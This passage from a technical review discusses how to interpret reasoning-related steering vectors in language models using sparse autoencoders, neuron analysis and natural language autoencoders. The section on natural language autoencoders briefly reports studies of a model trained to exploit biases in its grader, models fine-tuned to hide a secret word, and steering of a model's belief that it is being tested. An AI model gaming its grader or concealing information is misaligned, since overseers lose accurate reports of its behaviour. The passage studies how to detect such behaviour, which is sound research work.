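| Every fep is a wug. Mira is not a fep. Therefore, Mira is not a wug. | No | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
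| Every wug is a fep. Mira is a wug. Mira is a fep. | Yes | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

On the first pair, the word-order feature differs by 1.5 and the validity feature by 1.6, so the two features look almost the same. Over the first four arguments, the word-order feature averages 0.75 on both valid and invalid arguments, while the validity feature averages 1.7 on valid arguments and 0.2 on invalid ones.

The last row removes the connective, which should hardly change the activation of a validity feature. The set also needs the reverse case, such as "Mira is a wug. Therefore, the lamp is green", where the connective introduces a conclusion that doesn't follow.

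Invented words matter because models confuse validity with believability. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises about categories. Half had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was:

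| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues also computed steering vectors for validity and believability. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and prompt, and adding the believability vector could change the model's verdict on validity. An SAE feature chosen on arguments about familiar things, such as dogs and cats, could therefore easily track believability instead of validity. Invented words such as "wug" reduce this risk because nobody has beliefs about wugs. Tariq and colleagues used invented words in their study of negation for the same reason.

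Altering the premises tests whether a feature depends on the argument as a whole. Changing "Mira is a wug" to "Mira is a dap" breaks the argument, so a validity feature's activation should fall. Adding "Every dap is a lorp" to the original argument and then reversing it to "Every lorp is a dap" doesn't affect the conclusion about Mira, so the activation should not change. If the activation falls in both cases, the feature probably responds to unfamiliar or rearranged words.

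Some precautions apply to the whole set:

- The model has to be able to do the task. If it accepts the invalid arguments too, the absence of a validity feature is no surprise.
- If the prompt asks whether an argument is valid, a feature for the answer "yes" will look like a validity feature. Asking whether the argument is invalid on half of the questions separates them.
- Researchers should choose features on some invented words and argument forms and test them on others, then report how often the valid argument wins within a pair. A feature that tells the pairs apart 80% of the time is useful, though an unrestricted search for counterexamples would reject it.

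The same pairs can show what a steering vector does. Suppose a feature's average activation is 1.0 on valid arguments and 0.8 on invalid ones, and the vector raises these to 1.9 and 1.7. The activation has roughly doubled, so the feature would rank near the top of a list of changed features, but it separates valid from invalid arguments no better than before. If the averages went to 1.9 and 0.8, the vector would have strengthened a distinction that deduction needs. Returning the feature to its unsteered value on the valid arguments and raising it on the invalid ones would then show whether the model's verdict depends on it.

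## Errors that come from the sparse autoencoder itself

If no feature separates valid arguments from invalid ones, the language model may not represent validity, or the SAE may have failed to learn a feature for it. An SAE is a separate network that makes its own errors. It can miss part of what an intervention changed, and it can produce features that look meaningful but give little information about the model.

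### How much of the change the features miss

When both runs read the same text, the change in an activation splits into a part that the features describe and a part that they leave out:

$$\Delta h = \sum_j \Delta z_j\, d_j + \Delta e .$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the change in the reconstruction error. Its size can't be determined from an SAE's usual quality score, the share of variance in activations that the SAE explains. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B that explains 85% of this variance. If a typical activation lies 100 units from the average, such an SAE leaves an error of about 39 units ($100\sqrt{0.15}$). A steering vector 20 units long is about half as long as this error, so the SAE could miss most of the vector and still score 85%.

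It is therefore better to measure the error's share of the change itself:

$$\text{error share} = \frac{\sum_t \Delta h_t \cdot \Delta e_t}{\sum_t \lVert \Delta h_t \rVert^2} ,$$

where $t$ runs over tokens. The features' share, computed in the same way, brings the total to exactly 100%. Squared lengths don't add up like this, because the two parts can overlap.

For example, suppose the change is $(2, 1, 2)$ and the features account for $(2, 0, 1)$ of it. The error accounts for the remaining $(0, 1, 1)$. The effect of each part also depends on how sensitive the answer is to each direction. If the gradient of the logit difference is $(0.1, 0.6, 0.1)$, the result is:

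| | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Share of the change | 67% | 33% |
| Predicted rise in logit difference | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Share of the predicted effect | 30% | 70% |

A list of features for this vector would cover only 30% of the predicted effect, even if the labels were good. An experimenter can measure the effect directly by adding the features' part and the error's part separately to the unsteered run. If the error's part produces most of the gain in accuracy, the SAE can't explain the vector.

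Some of the error is easy to remove. A model predicts text less well when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) reduced this drop in performance by 20–50% by training the SAE to match the model's output probabilities, as well as its activations, for the last 25 million training tokens. An experimenter who finds a large error share could fine-tune the SAE this way and see whether the share falls.

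### Activations unlike the SAE's training data

Researchers train SAEs on activations from ordinary text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, the probability that any prompt would produce exactly the same activation as a steered run is zero. For an SAE, the distance between steered and natural activations matters more than whether they match exactly, and the theorem holds even when that distance is extremely small.

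*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows why distance from natural activations matters, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" If the activations for the days of the week lay around a circle with a radius of 10, a straight path between opposite sides would pass through the centre, 10 units from every natural activation. In the experiments, steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations kept them close.

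*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering generally moves activations further from natural ones and that this reduces the model's abilities. How quickly the SAE's reconstruction error grows depends on the steering vector and the SAE. Plotting this error against steering strength, for both the steering vector and random vectors of equal length, would show where the SAE stops being reliable. If the error jumps just below the strength that gives the best accuracy, the feature changes at that strength are poor evidence.

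A similar problem arises when researchers apply an SAE trained on a base model to a version later trained to follow instructions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested this with a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the transfer itself added little error. Both increases are large, though, since a rise of 0.863 means that the model typically gives the right next token only 42% of the probability it gave before. The test used web text, so it doesn't show how well the SAE transfers on conversations.

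OpenAI relied on this kind of transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which applied an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model to activations from conversations with later versions. SAEs have transferred well between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B but not between those of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much during fine-tuning. Even where transfer works, SAEs can be very inaccurate on a few activations with very large norms, such as the one at the start of a text.

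Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has the right features. Galichin and colleagues found none of their 46 reasoning features in an SAE trained on the base model. Such an SAE might reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations using features learned from the base model, but have no features for what fine-tuning added. It is worth measuring the error share separately on chat prompts and on the model's replies, and fine-tuning the SAE on the fine-tuned model if either share is high.

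### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for conclusions might become separate features for conclusions in proofs, court rulings and news reports. If steering raises the single feature's activation by 3.0, that feature will probably rank first when features are sorted by change. If the larger dictionary divides the same change among six features that rise by 0.5 each, all six may rank too low for anyone to inspect them.

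Absorption happens when a specific feature also represents a general concept on some inputs, leaving the general feature inactive where it should be active. The penalty on feature activity encourages this. Suppose an activation contains one unit of a "conclusion" direction and one unit of a perpendicular "therefore" direction. Representing these with two separate features takes a total activity of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The "conclusion" feature may then be inactive on "therefore", and a steering vector that strengthens conclusions may appear to strengthen only the word "therefore".

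Adding up contributions along one direction helps with both problems. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the total is

$$\sum_j \Delta z_j\, (d_j \cdot v) .$$

If the six narrow features all point almost exactly along $v$, their total is again about 3.0. The merged feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the "conclusion" direction, so its activity of 1.41 contributes 1.0, which is the correct amount. Repeating the analysis with smaller and larger dictionaries would show whether the result depends on dictionary size.

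Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the directions used to build artificial data. They made 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at once. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. If SAEs trained on language models behave the same way, they could easily miss a feature for a rare kind of inference.

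The artificial directions were random and active independently, which is unlikely to be true of concepts in a language model. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so failure isn't inevitable. Researchers who favour SAEs have designed versions to reduce absorption. One version, the Matryoshka SAE, has a nested dictionary whose smaller parts must reconstruct activations on their own. On the artificial data, it recovered somewhat more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common ones.

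### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the model and the SAEs were much smaller. Even with longer training, about 8% of features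 were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same change in activations equally well but split it into different features. Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If steering adds (1, 1), two features rise by 1 in dictionary A, while a single feature rises by 1.41 in dictionary B. Both reconstruct the change without error, so we can't tell from the reconstruction which description is closer to how the model works.

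Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The same paper also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. In an artificial test, 20 true features lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds divided this plane differently, and their features for it reappeared only about 25% of the time. If a steering vector acts within such a plane, its effect on the plane is reproducible, but the list of features describing that effect is not.

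Before naming a feature in a result, researchers should look for a matching feature in an SAE trained with another seed and check that steering changes both features by a similar amount. If they train their own SAEs, matches are easier to find with the older ReLU design. Only 0.3% of its features were unstable in GPT-2, but it explained less of the variance than TopK did at about the same sparsity (83% compared with 89%).

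### Random dictionaries and generous labels

A good test of an SAE's scores is whether a random dictionary can match them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' weights frozen at random values. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions move but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
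|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts. The milder version also nearly matched the trained SAE on automatic interpretability, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

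The milder version is only partly random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, so training can determine up to 36% of its squared length. With a fully random decoder or encoder, the SAE was clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Random directions matched the trained SAE in one test, where a single feature had to detect a known concept, but with tens of thousands of features to choose from, one may fit by chance.

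Automatic labels for SAE features can get high scores even when the language model has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared in this model, so stability distinguished it from a trained one.

The scoring method may partly explain this. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones. Random passages are easy to rule out, so a feature for "therefore" at the end of a proof could be labeled "mathematical writing" and still get a nearly perfect score.

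Testing labels on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature also makes the labels look better than they are. Suppose a label is right about 90% of both kinds of passage, but only 10 passages in 1,000 activate the feature. The label then fits nine of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the passages that fit the label activate the feature.

The scores carry some information, because stable features got perfect scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. But a label about logic needs a harder test that includes passages with the same topic and vocabulary that don't activate the feature. Running the whole steering analysis with a frozen-decoder SAE would also help. If its top five features also get names such as "logical conclusions", the names in the original list are not evidence of reasoning.

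### Finding a concept or testing for one

Peng and colleagues, who first argued in June 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovery, think many of the disappointing results come from using SAEs for the wrong task. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another comparison they cite, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE. They also point out that an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can't contain more information than the activation itself. SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, such as when they searched for concepts that predict which headlines people click on.

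It may help to use both an SAE and a linear probe on a reasoning vector. The SAE might reveal an unexpected rise in a feature for quantities, and a probe trained on new labelled examples could then test whether quantities really are involved. The probe reads the whole activation, including the part that the SAE leaves out, and it doesn't depend on a dictionary. But it can only test for the distinction its examples are labelled for, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

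Probes can also mislead when applied at the layer where the vector is added. If a probe's score is $\theta \cdot h + b$, adding $\alpha s$ to every activation raises every score by the same $\alpha\,\theta \cdot s$. If that amount is positive, valid and invalid arguments both look more valid, but the gap between their scores stays the same. The gap should be measured in later layers, because it can change only there, where attention heads and MLPs respond differently to the two arguments.

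### Reading neurons directly

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

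A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more detailed tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage or in random text. Replacing a neuron's activity with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing it. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features.

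Neurons have a big advantage for studying interventions, which is that they leave no reconstruction error. If $a_i$ is a neuron's activity and $w_i$ its output direction, the change in the MLP's output is exactly

$$\Delta\,\text{MLP} = \sum_i \Delta a_i\, w_i .$$

Using MLP neurons also avoids training a second dictionary, so there is no SAE seed to choose. But neurons can't be used to describe the steering vector itself, because the experimenter adds it directly to the residual stream. They show only how the MLPs respond to it, so the attention heads' response needs separate analysis.

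Researchers have had mixed reactions to the claim that neurons are this readable. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and how one defines a single job. It also isn't comparable with the 1.7% that an OpenAI project reported in 2023, because the models, tools and criteria have changed. The 95% accuracy comes from a comparison with random text, which is as easy a test for neurons as for SAE features.

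Strong activations are the easiest to describe, but steering may work through weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activity is in roughly the top or bottom 3% of its range. A steering vector could instead shift thousands of neurons slightly in a consistent direction. Together, these small changes could have a substantial effect, even though removing weak activations does little harm on ordinary text.

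In most recent models, a neuron's output also doesn't fully describe its state. Each neuron multiplies two inputs, one of which first passes through a smooth gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that each input can be positive or negative, and that the four combinations can have quite different functions. With the common SiLU gate, inputs of 0.6 and 1.4 (gated input first) give an output of about 0.54, and so do inputs of −1 and −2. Steering could move a neuron from one case to the other without changing its output, so both inputs are worth recording.

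### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic. One, the verbaliser, describes an activation in text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

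An NLA can describe concepts that an SAE has no feature for. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its grader. An SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a biased grader. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea directly, and agents using these descriptions could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data.

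NLAs can also detect some interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the belief that it was being tested, and the descriptions mentioned testing correspondingly more or less often. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their NLA named the concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, although they had trained it on layer 24. Reading only one later layer could therefore miss what a vector adds.

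In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing a steered run with an unsteered one. They fine-tuned models to conceal a secret word, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) recovered the word from these differences for most of the models. The differences lack the component that all ordinary activations share, and the same lack causes problems when an SAE encodes a steering vector directly. Further training on differences raised the rate at which a Qwen model's NLA mentioned secret words it hadn't trained on from 9.2% to 35.8%, but for a Gemma model the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

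The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the deeper objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better.

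Reasoning is especially difficult to interpret because the verbaliser can reason too. If an activation contains the premises "Every wug is a fep" and "Mira is a wug", the verbaliser might infer that Mira is a fep and attribute this conclusion to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains.

Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics test has the same weakness. Their model had to answer immediately, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description named a plausible method for solving the problem. A verbaliser that recognised the type of problem could have guessed such a method. The scores also fell later in training, even though reconstruction kept improving. Additional training against false claims made the descriptions more accurate but less likely to mention an injected concept.

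NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and the main training stage for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs. For a reasoning vector, it makes sense to describe a few important tokens in the steered run, the unsteered run and a run with a random vector. A judge can then compare the descriptions without knowing which run each came from.

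If the steered descriptions mention checking a rule more often, the experimenter can edit them to test whether the steering depends on rule-checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a half-finished poem and replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, then steered with the difference. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. The experimenter could likewise remove the mention of a rule from a description, compute the difference in the same way, and subtract it from the steered run. If this removed the gain on deduction problems, but an unrelated edit to the description did not, the description would have identified something that the steering vector depends on.
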